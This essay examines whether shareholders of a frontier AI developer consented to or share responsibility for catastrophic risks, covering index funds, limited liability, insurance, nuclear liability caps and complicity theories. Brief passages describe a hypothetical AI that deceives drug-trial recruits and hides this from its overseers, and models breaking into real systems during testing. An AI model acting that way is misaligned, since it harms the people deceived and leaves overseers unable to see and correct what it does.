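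Removing directors is another way to enforce a duty, but ordinary shareholders have little power to do it. Anthropic warned them that its structure may make it difficult to replace directors and managers, as Law360 reported in *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, can also remove the directors it elects. Its financially disinterested trustees may be the public's best hope inside the company, but Mowshowitz is doubtful. He reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust, and he thinks the trust is better suited to good governance in general than to AI safety. Someone injured by an Anthropic model could still sue the company for the injury itself, since section 367 restricts only suits over the balancing duty.

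### Shareholders who never chose the shares

The case that investors have consented is strongest for someone who read the prospectus, thought about it and bought shares with their own money. Many of the people whose savings are in Anthropic will have done none of this. Before the offering, Anthropic considered setting aside up to 20 percent of the shares for individual investors, according to *Anthropic weighs up to 20% of IPO for retail* (Dina, 2026). Even at that maximum, four-fifths of the shares would have gone to institutions, which mostly invest other people's money.

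Index funds are the clearest example. An index is a list of companies that a provider draws up by fixed rules, and an index fund buys whatever is on the list. On 21 December 2026, Anthropic will join the Nasdaq-100, an index of the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. Funds that track the index will then have to buy its shares, whatever their managers think of the prospectus.

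More than 200 investment products with over $800 billion in assets follow the Nasdaq-100. Inquisitr's *Anthropic to join Nasdaq-100, with roughly $6 billion in fund buying expected* (2026) cites market estimates that these funds will buy about $6 billion of the shares, including $4.5 billion by Invesco QQQ alone. JPMorgan analyst Min Moon expects more than $12 billion of demand, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界's *Anthropic(ANT.US)将于本月获纳入纳指100，数十亿美元被动买盘蓄势待发* (2026). Someone with $10,000 in a typical Nasdaq-100 fund will own about $75 of Anthropic on the lower estimate and about $150 on the higher one.

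Until 2026 these savers would have had longer to notice, because a newly public company used to wait months to join the index. Nasdaq (2026) changed the rules from 1 May, after a public consultation of less than four weeks. Under the "Fast Entry" rule in Nasdaq's *Index Methodology* (2026), a new company can join early if its market value would place it among the 40 largest members. Nasdaq checks this at the end of the company's seventh trading day, and the company can join after 15 trading days. Anthropic qualified, but its entry fell so close to the index's annual review that Nasdaq included it in the review instead.

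Nasdaq (2026) explained in its summary of the consultation that delays for large new companies had opened a gap between what investors expect and what the index represents. The concern is reasonable, since people who buy a fund of the largest companies presumably want it to include new ones that are large enough.

S&P Dow Jones Indices, which runs the S&P 500, considered similar changes but decided not to exempt very large companies from its requirements on profitability, time since listing and the proportion of shares available to trade, as Markets Media reported in *S&P does not change megacap eligibility for indices*. Two savers who are equally cautious about AI may therefore differ in whether they own Anthropic this winter, because their funds follow different indexes.

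People can consent to let someone else choose for them. A patient who lets the anaesthetist pick the drug has consented to the drug. Similarly, a saver who buys an index fund agrees to own whatever the index contains. The saver can usually sell at any time and has little to lose from any one company, so that seems enough to count as consent to a possible loss of $75. It is much weaker evidence that the saver has accepted anything in Anthropic's list of warnings, especially if they bought the fund years before Anthropic's offering and never heard about the new entry rule.

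Pension savers often have less say in what they invest in. Many employers enrol workers automatically and put their contributions in a default fund unless the workers choose another. In a traditional pension scheme that promises a fixed income, trustees or managers usually choose the investments. A member who doesn't want to invest in Anthropic may have to leave the scheme to avoid it.

Indirect ownership is also more common than direct ownership. In the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey of household finances, 58 percent of US families owned shares, either directly or through funds and retirement accounts, but only 21 percent owned any directly. At least 37 percent owned shares only through an intermediary. These figures cover shares in general, so they don't show how many families will own part of Anthropic, but they suggest that "the investors agreed" poorly describes how most shareholding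 households come to own part of a company. They don't settle whether these savers share responsibility for what the company does.

Employees who receive part of their pay in shares may know more about the danger than any outside investor, and Marks's remark that senior staff are the most concerned suggests that many do. But the shares come with a job, and someone who needs the salary or has moved countries for the work can't refuse them as easily as an outside investor can. This pressure is milder than the officer's threat of imprisonment in Dougherty's example, and highly paid researchers usually have other offers, so their acceptance of the financial risk is probably valid. It may also be the best-informed acceptance in the company, but it covers only their own pay.

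## How limited liability divides the losses

If an Anthropic system caused a disaster, none of these shareholders would have to pay the victims out of their own savings, however they came to own their shares. The company would owe the damages, and it could pay only out of what it owns. Suppose the assets it has left for the victims are worth A and a court awards damages of D. If D is larger than A, the company is judgment-proof, meaning that it can't pay what it owes. The shareholders together lose at most A, and the victims go without

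max(0, D − A).

If a company with $3 billion in assets causes $10 billion in damages, its shareholders lose $3 billion and the victims bear the other $7 billion. If the damages are $100 billion, the shareholders still lose $3 billion and the victims bear $97 billion.

A can be much smaller than a company's stock market value. Anthropic's market value of $1.58 trillion in early December 2026 largely reflected hopes for future profits, which a disaster could end overnight. In US bankruptcy, lenders who hold collateral are paid before injured people, who share what is left with the company's other creditors, as the law professors Henry Hansmann and Reinier Kraakman explain in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts* (1991). A company that borrows more against its assets therefore leaves less for anyone it injures.

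### Why lenders can charge for the risk and strangers cannot

Lenders can lose money in a bankruptcy too, but they set their terms in advance. Suppose a safe government bond pays 4 percent, and a bank thinks a company has a 5 percent chance of failing within a year and repaying nothing. A $100 loan at 4 percent would bring back $98.80 on average. To match the bond, the bank has to charge about 9.5 percent. If the company won't pay that much, the bank can buy the bond instead.

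Frank Easterbrook, a federal judge, and Daniel Fischel, a law professor, gave the classic defence of limited liability in *Limited Liability and the Corporation* (1985). They call lenders, suppliers, employees and consumers voluntary creditors, and argue that these creditors receive compensation in advance for the risk that the company can't pay. Lenders can also write limits on risky behaviour into the loan contract.

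An involuntary creditor is someone a company owes money because it injured them, not because they chose to deal with it. A person who catches an engineered virus never had a chance to read the AI developer's accounts, ask for better terms or refuse the risk. The developer therefore pays nothing in advance for the possibility that it will be unable to compensate them. Easterbrook and Fischel accept that this is a drawback of limited liability.

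Hansmann and Kraakman would ask whether the injured person could have assessed the risk beforehand and declined to deal with the company. Some customers may meet this test and others may not. A business that lets Claude manage its accounts may well have been able to do both, but a patient whose hospital loses its computers to a criminal using Claude could not. The test resembles the information and voluntariness conditions for valid consent.

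### The case for making shareholders pay the rest

Hansmann and Kraakman argued that when a company can't fully pay its involuntary creditors, each shareholder should owe part of the shortfall in proportion to their stake. In their example, a hotel fire causes damages that exceed the hotel company's assets by $200 million. An investor with 5 percent of the shares would owe $10 million. Under the stricter rule that applies to partners in many businesses, a wealthy investor might owe the whole $200 million if the other owners had no money.

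Their main argument is that a company has a reason to spend too little on precautions if strangers will bear part of the damage it causes. Its shares can also be a good investment even when its business does more harm than good, so hazardous industries attract too much money. If shareholders owed the damages that the company couldn't pay, they would pay less for shares in a dangerous company, and the company would find it harder to raise money.

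Easterbrook and Fischel reply that limited liability makes large companies possible. Someone who could lose their house over a single share would buy very few shares, watch each company's managers closely, and want to know whether the other shareholders could pay their part. Rich investors would have more to lose, so they would value a share less than poor investors would, and shares would have no single market price. Managers might also turn down worthwhile but risky projects, such as a new drug that will probably fail. With limited liability, an investor can own small parts of hundreds of companies and let most of them take such risks.

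Most of these objections are much weaker against a proportional rule, because shareholders who owe only their own part have no need to check anyone else's wealth. Hansmann and Kraakman consider an investor who has put $5,000 of a $100,000 portfolio into one company. If the damages were five times the company's value, that investor would lose about $25,000, which is painful but not ruinous. A saver with $75 of Anthropic in an index fund would owe about $375. California had a proportional rule from 1849 to 1931, apparently without crippling its industry.

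Evasion is a harder problem. Shareholders might sell as soon as they heard of an accident, so Hansmann and Kraakman would usually hold liable whoever owned the shares when victims filed claims or when managers learned that claims were very likely, whichever came first. Companies might also sell their most dangerous operations to owners with little to lose. The law professor Joseph Grundfest objected that investors could use derivatives, contracts whose value follows the share price, instead of owning shares. Foreign shareholders might be out of reach of US courts.

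Hansmann and Kraakman concede that the merits of limited liability depend on facts that are hard to establish, but they put the burden of proof on its defenders. That seems right for harm to bystanders, because the benefits to investors and borrowers, though large, don't explain why an injured stranger should pay for them.

### Whether uncompensated victims exist

Daniel Schley, a lawyer, thinks the dispute concerns a "phantom problem". In *Is Owning Stock an Abnormally Dangerous Activity?* (2020), he asks where all the uncompensated victims are. He attributes their absence to insurers, lenders, directors and officers, who also suffer if a company fails and so stop it from taking excessive risks. He adds that limited liability should have raised Californian share prices if it let shareholders pass costs to other people, but prices did not rise when the state introduced it.

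The asbestos industry had many such victims. By 1991, asbestos claims had bankrupted eleven major companies in nine years, according to a judicial report that Hansmann and Kraakman cite. The best known, Johns-Manville, put $1.7 billion, most of its value, into a trust for the people it had injured. The trust ran out of money after settling 25,000 of more than 140,000 claims, and the remaining claims were worth an estimated $6 billion. Johns-Manville's insurers, lenders and directors did not prevent this.

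Counting bankruptcies also misses some victims. If a company with $3 billion in assets does $10 billion of damage, the victims may accept $2.5 billion to avoid the delay and uncertainty of a trial. The company survives, but the victims are still $7.5 billion short. The Californian evidence is also weak, because shareholders there rarely faced large injury claims in that period, so a change in the rule might not have moved share prices much.

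Schley may still be right about ordinary accidents, since Hansmann and Kraakman themselves call asbestos claims the most catastrophic injury claims up to that time. But a frontier AI catastrophe would be much more like asbestos than like an ordinary accident, because the damage could far exceed what the company owns.

Schley's argument about control is stronger. Directors and officers, not ordinary shareholders, decide how much capital and insurance a company holds. He would make shareholders personally liable only if they control those decisions and fail to take reasonable care. A saver with an index fund has no such control, whereas Anthropic's founders have much more.

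Making controllers liable would put pressure on the people who can change what a company does. But it would raise little money for victims if most of the controllers' wealth were in the company's shares, because a disaster that bankrupted the company would also make those shares worthless.

### An illustrative example

The numbers in this example are illustrative. A company is worth $1.75 trillion, as Anthropic was after its first day of trading. It is considering a step, such as releasing a much more capable model. The step has a 99 percent chance of adding $0.35 trillion to the company's value and a 1 percent chance of destroying the company and killing 10 million people. At $10 million per life, which is in the range US agencies use to judge safety rules, the deaths amount to a loss of $100 trillion.

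| In trillions of dollars | Success (99%) | Catastrophe (1%) | Average result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| **Shareholders** | +0.35 | −1.75 | +0.33 |
| **Outsiders** | 0 | −100 | −1.00 |
| **Total** | +0.35 | −101.75 | −0.67 |

On average, shareholders gain about $0.33 trillion (0.99 × 0.35 − 0.01 × 1.75), and outsiders lose $1 trillion (0.01 × 100). Directors who cared only about the share price would go ahead. If the catastrophe happened, shareholders would bear $1.75 trillion of the $101.75 trillion total loss, or less than 2 percent.

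Shareholders would profit from the step, on average, as long as the chance of catastrophe stayed below about 17 percent. When outsiders' losses are included, the step does more harm than good, on average, once that chance exceeds about 0.34 percent. If the chance is between those figures, a company that follows its shareholders' financial interests will take the step even though it makes people as a whole worse off.

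The table leaves out customers, who might gain far more from a better model than they pay for it. If they gain only when the step succeeds, their benefit would have to be worth about $0.68 trillion to bring the total to zero. That is nearly twice the shareholders' gain, but a model that helped cure a common cancer might be worth more. So the example doesn't prove that the step is bad for the world. But shareholders profit from it whether or not the customers' benefit is large enough.

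Owning shares can also change whether the gamble is in someone's own interest. If the 10 million victims are a random sample of the world's population, each person has about a 1 in 82,000 chance of dying, which costs them $122 at the same value per life. An investor with ten shares at Anthropic's first-day closing price gains about $183 on average, for a net gain of $61, while a neighbour with no shares is $122 worse off.

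Under unlimited liability with the proportional rule, the owner of those ten shares would owe about $54,600 after the catastrophe. But shareholders as a group would owe $98 trillion, nearly a year of world economic output, and courts could never collect most of it. The step would stop being profitable only if shareholders expected to pay about a third of what they owed.

### What insurance can cover

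Insurance could protect victims without making shareholders liable, if the company bought enough of it. In the example, a fair premium for covering the deaths would be 1 percent of $100 trillion, or $1 trillion. The company would have little reason to pay that, because without insurance the catastrophe costs its shareholders only $17.5 billion on average. They can't lose more than the company is worth. The economist Steven Shavell showed that when a possible loss is far enough above a company's value, limited liability gives its owners a reason to buy no insurance.

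Insurers also have reasons not to sell this insurance. They can cover house fires because only a few customers' houses burn down in any year. A pandemic or an attack on power grids could produce millions of claims at once. Easterbrook and Fischel's defence of limited liability is therefore weakest for catastrophes. They rely on insurance to reduce the losses that limited liability imposes on strangers, but they admit that insurers may refuse to cover risks that tend to strike together and will exclude very large losses.

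Anthropic warned investors that insurers might be unable to cover a catastrophe because their capacity and expertise are limited, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). Capacity is the money available to pay claims. Expertise matters because insurers usually set prices from past claims, and there are none for AI catastrophes.

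Anthropic's insurance has already failed to fully cover a much smaller loss, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic's IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big*. Anthropic also disclosed that it has given uncapped indemnities, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. If a disaster triggered those indemnities, their holders could compete with injured strangers for the same assets.

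### The limit on nuclear liability

Nuclear power is the clearest precedent for investors wanting more protection than limited liability offers. In the 1950s, companies told Congress that they would abandon nuclear power unless it capped their liability for accidents. Congress agreed in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which required operators to arrange financial cover up to a limit and freed them and their suppliers from liability beyond it.

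In 1957, the Price-Anderson Act limited liability for a nuclear accident to $560 million, most of which the government promised to pay. A government study that year estimated that the worst accident could cause up to $7 billion in property damage. On those figures, victims could have been left with more than $6.4 billion in uncompensated losses, not counting deaths.

People who lived near two planned nuclear plants in North and South Carolina challenged the cap. In *Duke Power Co. v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), the Supreme Court held that the cap affected them enough for them to sue. It accepted a lower court's finding that the plants would probably not go ahead without the Act, which meant that the limit on the residents' compensation was also helping to bring the danger to their neighbourhood.

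The residents still lost. The Court held that the Act gave them a reasonable substitute for the right to sue for full damages. The Act guaranteed a compensation fund and required the companies to give up some of their legal defences. Congress had also promised to do whatever was necessary to protect the public if the damage exceeded the cap, but that promise did not entitle a victim to any particular sum.

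Nuclear power may have been a good bargain for the public even though companies refused to build without a cap on their liability. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil points out in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (2024) that it has proved much safer than coal or gas. A company may refuse a good gamble because it can't survive losing. The residents also faced a possible loss they couldn't survive, but they had no comparable power to delay the project until someone met their terms.

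Weil rejects the Price-Anderson model for frontier AI. He argues that regulators know how to make nuclear plants safe, so a liability cap can be combined with strict safety rules, but that nobody knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. He therefore wants developers or their insurers to bear the risk of the worst outcomes, since they are in the best position to look for new ways to reduce it.

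### Charging developers before a catastrophe

Weil proposes making developers pay heavily for near misses, while they still have money. He imagines an AI system that recruits people for a drug trial by deceiving them and hides this from its human overseers. One hundred participants suffer $100,000 of harm each, so ordinary compensation totals $10 million. A jury also finds that using the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. Multiplying the two gives an expected cost of $2 billion, so Weil would add that amount in punitive damages (payments beyond compensation), or $20 million per participant.

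US courts usually require malice or recklessness before they award punitive damages, and they hesitate to award a large multiple of the compensation, which in this case is 200 times. Weil thinks state courts or legislatures could change these rules. Cristian Trout, an independent researcher, objects in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) that courts' estimates of catastrophes that never happened would vary widely, so developers might benefit more from good lawyers than from safety work.

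A difficulty with Weil's scheme is that the punitive damages would depend heavily on the jury's estimate of the risk. Suppose an organisation sued over one of Anthropic's near misses, in which models broke into real computer systems during testing. If the jury thought the test had carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, the punitive damages would be $100 million. If it thought the chance was 1 in 100, they would be $10 billion. Weil fairly replies that regulators have to make similar estimates, and that a jury can at least examine how the system failed. But he accepts that his scheme would work poorly if a catastrophe came without smaller failures first.

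The money would also go mostly to the wrong people, because the hundred trial participants would share $2 billion for a risk that fell on everybody. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil considers sending part of such awards to an AI safety fund, which would spread the benefit more widely.

Trout would charge developers before anything goes wrong. Anyone training a model above a certain size would have to join a government programme and pay a fee for each training run. The fee would depend on how likely experts thought various disasters were and how much harm the government expected them to cause. The government would spend some of the money on safety research.

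Developers would be among the experts, and they would have a reason to play down the danger. Trout would pay respondents using a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum, in which each respondent gives an answer and predicts how others will answer. If 30 percent of the experts say that a disaster is likely, but on average they predicted that only 15 percent would, that answer earns a higher reward because it is more common than expected. In theory, each respondent does best by answering honestly if most others do. Trout would also consider ignoring a developer's own answer when setting its fee.

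Experts who answer honestly can still be wrong, and they disagree enormously about AI. In the illustrative example, a 1 percent chance of catastrophe would mean a fee of $1 trillion, and the company would abandon the step. If the experts put the chance at 0.01 percent, the fee would be $10 billion and the company would easily pay it. The scheme would let the government turn expert opinion into a price, but any error in the opinion would carry over to the price.

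In *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (2025), Ben Gil Friedman, a law student, proposes instead that frontier AI developers cover one another. If one caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all of it, the others would owe the rest, and riskier companies would owe more. Nuclear operators have had a similar arrangement since 1975. Each must contribute if an accident at another's plant costs more than that plant's insurance covers.

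Friedman hopes that companies would then watch their rivals and share safety tools with them, because one company's recklessness could cost them all money. He suggests that the company at fault should normally exhaust its own funds first, so that companies don't rely on their rivals' money. He concedes that the plan would have little effect if courts rarely found AI companies liable.

The shared fund could still be far too small. Friedman notes that the COVID-19 pandemic cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. It would take about ten companies as valuable as Anthropic to match that on paper, and fewer than ten exist. A catastrophe on that scale would probably also make investors sell shares in every AI company at once, which would shrink the fund just when victims needed it.

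### Whether compensation can replace consent

Even if one of these schemes fully compensated every survivor, they might still not have agreed to the risk. If Ben takes Ana's laptop without asking and leaves its full price on her desk, she has lost no money, but he has still wronged her because the decision to sell was hers. Lawyers say a property rule protects something when others need the owner's agreement to take it, and a liability rule protects it when they only need to pay for the damage.

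The law uses liability rules for most accidents, partly because a driver can't negotiate with every pedestrian. Robert Nozick, among other philosophers, thought compensation could make it permissible to impose some risks without consent. This view is most plausible when money can restore what the victim lost, as when a company pays a hospital to replace its damaged computers. It is much less plausible for deaths. The $10 million figure comes from what people will pay or accept for small changes in risk, and hardly anyone would agree to die for $10 million.

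A company could instead pay people for bearing the risk, as it pays a bank through a higher interest rate. In the illustrative example, the fair payment would be $122 to every person on Earth, but the shareholders' entire average gain would cover only $40 each. Even if the company found the other $82, people, unlike the bank, would have no chance to refuse, so some might receive a fair price for a risk they would have turned down.

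After extinction, there would be no company to pay compensation, no court to order it and nobody to receive it. The threat of damages would not deter anyone either, since shareholders would already have lost everything. Fees and punitive damages that developers pay before a catastrophe could still make them more careful, but the government couldn't use that money to compensate anyone after extinction. Trout acknowledges that governments, too, are judgment-proof against existential risks.

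Compensating everyone in advance for a 1 percent chance of extinction would cost $100,000 per person, or about $820 trillion, several times the world's annual output. For a one in a million chance, it would cost $10 per person, or about $82 billion, which is less than Anthropic raised in its offering. But nobody could verify that the chance was so small, and people who thought it was closer to 10 percent would have no way to hand back the $10 and avoid the risk.

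## Whether buying shares authorises a company to endanger others

Suppose Dan is late for a flight and pays a driver extra to race through a crowded town. Dan can't give permission on the pedestrians' behalf, because consent waives only a person's own claims. His consent does make him a willing participant, which worsens his own position. If the car hits a pedestrian, she has a complaint against Dan as well as the driver.

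"The investors consented to endangering other people" is ambiguous in the same way. It is false if it means that they gave the company permission that binds the public, but it may be true if it means that they willingly took part. They may then be complicit, which means sharing responsibility for a wrong that someone else carries out. But Dan asked for the speeding and paid the person who did it, whereas most shareholders ask a company for nothing in particular, and many pay a previous owner rather than the company. So it isn't obvious that shareholders take part in what the company does.

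### How a board might act for each shareholder

The philosopher Bruce Langtry (2002), in *The Ethics of Shareholding*, argued that it is wrong to buy shares in a company that keeps behaving badly unless you are able and willing to stop it. His argument depends on what it means to authorise someone, and he distinguishes three senses of the word:

- **Permission.** A landowner lets someone drive across her field. She won't hinder the driver or complain afterwards.
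- **Empowerment.** A government minister authorises the police to see confidential records. She uses her own right to other people's cooperation to get the police what they need.
- **Appointment.** A client authorises a lawyer to settle a lawsuit. The lawyer becomes the client's agent and acts on the client's behalf.

Langtry thinks shareholders authorise a company's board by appointing it, and that this makes them responsible for more than they intend. If Alice tells an agent to buy her a luxury car and he buys a Jaguar, he buys it on her behalf even though she never authorised a Jaguar in particular. But people normally take an appointment to exclude illegal, immoral or unduly dangerous methods. If Alice asks someone to deliver a message and he speeds to get there on time, he probably doesn't speed on her behalf. Words or habits can remove these limits, as when a crime boss sends someone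 to collect a debt and both know that this includes violence.

The main argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. It is generally wrong to let someone commit a series of wrongs on your behalf if you can prevent that without violating their rights.
2. A company's board directs the broad pattern of the company's activities on behalf of every shareholder.
3. A small investor may be unable to stop a company's wrongs, but can keep them from being done on her behalf. The only way to do so is not to buy the shares.
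4. Therefore, you may buy shares in a company that is set to go on doing wrong only if you are able and willing to prevent it.

The argument depends most on Premise 2. Langtry defends it by tracing a manager's authority back to the shareholders. A manager can sign a contract for the company because the chief executive gave her that power. The chief executive got his power from the board, and the board got its power from the shareholders, who elect the directors and can remove them. Langtry adds that the authority comes from all the shareholders, including those who lost the vote, just as a court's ruling carries the authority of the whole court, not only that of the judges in the majority. He concludes that each shareholder appoints the board, on condition that the others do too.

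One objection is that people who buy shares on their phones aren't thinking about appointing anybody. Langtry replies that people who sign a contract without reading it are still bound by it. That reply is consistent with the earlier conclusion that buying shares doesn't waive a claim to physical safety, even though most buyers never think about that either. A waiver removes a person's protection against being killed, so it needs strong evidence. It takes less evidence to show that someone who chose to own part of a business shares some responsibility for how it is run.

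Anthropic is a harder case for premise 2 than the companies Langtry had in mind. Its trust and its founders between them choose the directors, and Anthropic explained in its prospectus that neither the trust's shares nor the founders' special share carries any right to profits. So the people who own the profits mostly don't choose the board. Langtry could answer that buyers accept this arrangement when they buy. They do, but only as a ship's passengers accept the captain's command, without having chosen who holds it.

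### The letter to the board

Premise 3 would fail if a shareholder could keep her shares but withhold her authorisation. Langtry imagines that Alice writes to the board as soon as she buys her shares, telling the directors that they may pursue the company's mission only if they allow no pattern of wrongdoing. She also investigates the company and sends the directors her criticisms.

Langtry doubts that Alice's letter can make her authorisation conditional. If the board allowed the wrongdoing anyway, her authorisation would lapse and she would own shares without authorising the board, but he has already argued that every shareholder authorises it. This reply is too quick, because it assumes the claim that her letter puts in doubt. Langtry seems to see the problem, since he offers readers who disagree a weaker conclusion, that a small investor must either stay out or take active and adequate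 steps to distance herself from the misconduct.

The weaker conclusion is easier to accept, but it is still demanding. Someone who bought Anthropic shares, read the warnings about loss of control and did nothing would not meet its requirements.

### Funds and compulsory pensions

Langtry extends the argument to people who own shares through another company. In Langtry's example, Sarah is thinking of buying shares in Grubstake, an investment company that owns a small part of Finkcorp, which persistently does wrong. Langtry sees no problem for her if Grubstake bought into Finkcorp by an isolated mistake. But if Grubstake has a policy of buying small stakes in such companies, Langtry thinks she should not buy the shares, because its board would carry out that policy on her behalf.

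He reaches the same result if Grubstake buys a wide range of companies on financial criteria and can foresee that a significant number of them will be bad. He argues that if it is wrong to endanger a child, it is wrong whether you aim to do it or only foresee that you will.

An index fund is close to this last case, since anyone who reads the index's rules can foresee that a very large AI company will qualify. On Langtry's view, a saver could be complicit in what Anthropic does even if Anthropic is only a small holding in the saver's fund. This is harsh on someone who has never heard of those rules. Langtry defends the view by arguing that avoiding the problem costs investors little, because they can find good returns elsewhere.

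He makes an exception for people who would have to sacrifice a lot to avoid investing. He gives the example of Australian academics who had to join a particular pension scheme or give up their careers, and thinks some of them could be excused for joining. But he compares them to someone who breaks a promise to attend a wedding because the journey has become dangerous. That person did nothing wrong by staying at home and still owes the couple an apology. Similarly, a member of a compulsory scheme may have a duty to lobby its board to screen its investments.

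### Lending money to a burglar

Martin Sandbu, a *Financial Times* writer who has worked on business ethics at the Wharton School, asks in *Stakeholder Duties* (2012) why investors should be responsible at all. He imagines a skilled burglar just out of prison who needs money for lock picks and a crowbar. You can lend him the money at interest, as a bondholder would, or fund him in return for whatever loot remains after he has paid himself a salary, as a shareholder would. Most people think you would share the blame either way, and Sandbu examines three explanations for why.

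One explanation is that you enable the burglaries, since they wouldn't happen without your money. Sandbu thinks this fails for public companies. They raise money from so many people that one investor's refusal doesn't stop them, and most trades are between investors and give the company no money. If investors instead enable the company as a group, the people who bought newly issued shares would always be more responsible than those who bought them later. People who funded BP decades ago would then be more to blame for its 2010 oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico than the people who owned it when it happened, which Sandbu finds hard to believe.

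Another explanation is that you are responsible because you profit from the burglaries, but that would make some people with no connection to the company about as responsible as its shareholders. Many shareholders never take a payment from the company and make their money by selling their shares to somebody else at a higher price. Someone who trades derivatives on the shares can make almost the same profit, and so can an investor in burglar alarms, which sell better when there are more burglaries.

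Sandbu accepts the third explanation, that the burglar acts partly on your behalf. To isolate it, he changes the story so that the burglar sells hundreds or thousands of tradable certificates, each promising part of the loot. You buy one cent's worth from a previous holder because you think the price will rise. You haven't enabled anything, and you may never receive any loot. Sandbu suspects you have still done something wrong, because you are "in on the act".

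Sandbu uses an example from the philosopher Margaret Gilbert to explain how this could be true of people who have never met. Peter and Rita have agreed that Rita will choose where they go on holiday. Once she has chosen, they are both committed to going there, even if Peter doesn't yet know where it is. In the same way, the people who set up a company commit themselves to a procedure for making decisions, and anyone who buys their shares takes their place. Bondholders only have a contract with the company, so Sandbu thinks they bear much less responsibility. He allows that ignorance and powerlessness can reduce a shareholder's blame. If they don't, the shareholder may have a duty to sell, or to vote against the wrongdoing even if that costs her money.

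This version fits Anthropic's unusual structure better, because Peter shares in the plan even though he leaves the choice to Rita. A weakness is that Peter knows Rita and intends to go on holiday with her, whereas many shareholders don't intend to act jointly with anyone.

In *Does Kutz's Theory of Joint Action Attribute Responsibility to Shareowners?*, Smith (2014) raises this objection against the legal philosopher Christopher Kutz, who argues that people are accountable for what a group does if they intentionally take part in it. Kutz would make shareholders pay, without limit, for harm their company causes but can't pay for itself. Smith replies that shareholders intentionally take part in the stock market, not in the companies whose shares they hold. On her view, they aren't accountable for a company's particular acts, but they are accountable for any gains that come from wrongdoing.

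Smith's description fits a saver whose fund bought Anthropic shares automatically, but it fits someone who chose Anthropic for its mission much less well. How far a shareholder takes part seems to depend on how she came to own the shares, and neither Langtry nor Sandbu makes much allowance for this.

### When the wrong is a risk

Langtry and Sandbu both assume a company that is already doing wrong. A frontier AI developer is accused of exposing people to a catastrophe that may never happen, so its investors could say there is nothing yet to be complicit in.

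That reply doesn't work if exposing people to the risk is itself wrong. Suppose a taxi company lets its drivers work drunk every night and nobody has crashed yet. The company is already wronging everyone on the road, and a shareholder who knows this can't wait for the first death before she objects. If developing frontier AI is more like careful driving, which also puts pedestrians at some risk, the company does no wrong for its shareholders to share. Complicity extends the company's responsibility to its shareholders, so whether the company is doing wrong has to be settled separately.

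If the catastrophe happened, investors might be responsible for more than having run a risk. Langtry describes a parent who tells a babysitter to give a child a drink from one of the bottles on the kitchen table. One bottle contains weedkiller, and the babysitter happens to pick it. Langtry argues that the parent is responsible for the child being given poison, not just for creating a danger. By the same reasoning, a shareholder who authorised a gamble couldn't say afterwards that she had authorised only the gamble. Selling her shares wouldn't always end her responsibility, because Langtry thinks withdrawing an agent's authority normally affects only what the agent does next. If Anthropic trained a model while she owned shares and the model caused a disaster after she sold them, she would still have been one of the people for whom it was trained.

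Both conclusions depend on what the investor knew or should have known. In the Netherlands or New York, a buyer who looked into the matter and sincerely concluded that the risk was close to zero is much less to blame than one who thought it was 10 percent. But an investor who buys the shares because she expects AI to outperform people at almost every kind of work can't easily claim she disbelieved the warnings, because she has accepted many of the assumptions behind them.

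The warnings in the prospectus are also stronger evidence that buyers authorised danger to others than that they accepted a danger to their own lives. Langtry thinks explicit statements can cancel the usual limit on dangerous methods, and Anthropic told buyers that its safeguards were incomplete before they bought shares. A buyer could answer that the company's stated purpose is the responsible development of AI and that she authorised nothing else. That answer is fair at first, but it gets weaker each time the board tolerates a breach and she keeps her shares, because Langtry holds that a limit ceases to apply if nobody enforces it.

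### New money and old shares

About 98 cents of every dollar investors paid in the public offering went to Anthropic, according to the figures it gave at the closing. The private sale to seven technology companies was also all new money. So the offering funded the company, unlike purchases on Nasdaq since then.

Later buyers still help Anthropic indirectly. Their demand holds up the share price, which lets Anthropic raise more money from each new share it sells and pay its staff in more valuable shares. Sandbu notes that people also pay more for new shares when they know they can resell them. But he is right that this indirect help is much weaker than giving the company cash directly.

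His BP example is less convincing when applied to the buyers in the offering. Blaming BP's early shareholders seems absurd partly because their money had little to do with a well that BP drilled decades later. Anthropic's buyers knew the company had committed to enormous spending on computing power. If one of them sold after a week and a model trained on that computing power later caused a disaster, it would not be absurd to say she had helped pay for it.

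The seven technology companies show why responsibility has to depend on funding as well as delegation. They invested an average of $3.7 billion, and their shares have no votes except where the law requires them. Sandbu thinks shareholders delegate their authority partly by voting. If only votes counted, a saver with ten ordinary shares would be more responsible for Anthropic's conduct than a company that invested billions of dollars in it, which can't be right. Sandbu also accepts that a bank may enable a borrower who can't get money anywhere else.

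### Whether one small purchase matters

An investor who bought ten shares in the offering paid $830, or about one 110-millionth of what Anthropic received. The price jumped on the first day of trading, so the banks would almost certainly have found another buyer for her shares. Her purchase therefore made no difference, and she may conclude that she bears no responsibility.

Moral philosophers discuss this problem in relation to shopping. Katz (2023), in *Consumer Complicity and the Problem of Individual Causal Efficacy*, considers a large chain store that sells dresses made by enslaved children. Suppose the store would drop the dresses if fewer than 10,000 people bought them, but a million do, so one more customer changes nothing. Katz argues that this customer can contribute to the wrong without making a difference to it.

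He defends this with an example. Ten thousand strangers each throw a rock at a man, all the rocks hit him at once, and ten would have been enough to kill him. No single thrower made a difference, since the man would have died anyway, but it is very hard to accept that none of them helped to kill him. Similarly, if a measure needs three votes and gets four, each of the four voters can say it would have passed without her, yet together they passed it.

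Katz's point also supports the explanation that Sandbu rejected. Sandbu thought that because no single investor makes a difference, investors don't enable a company. But if people can contribute without making a difference, buyers in the offering did help enable what Anthropic does next.

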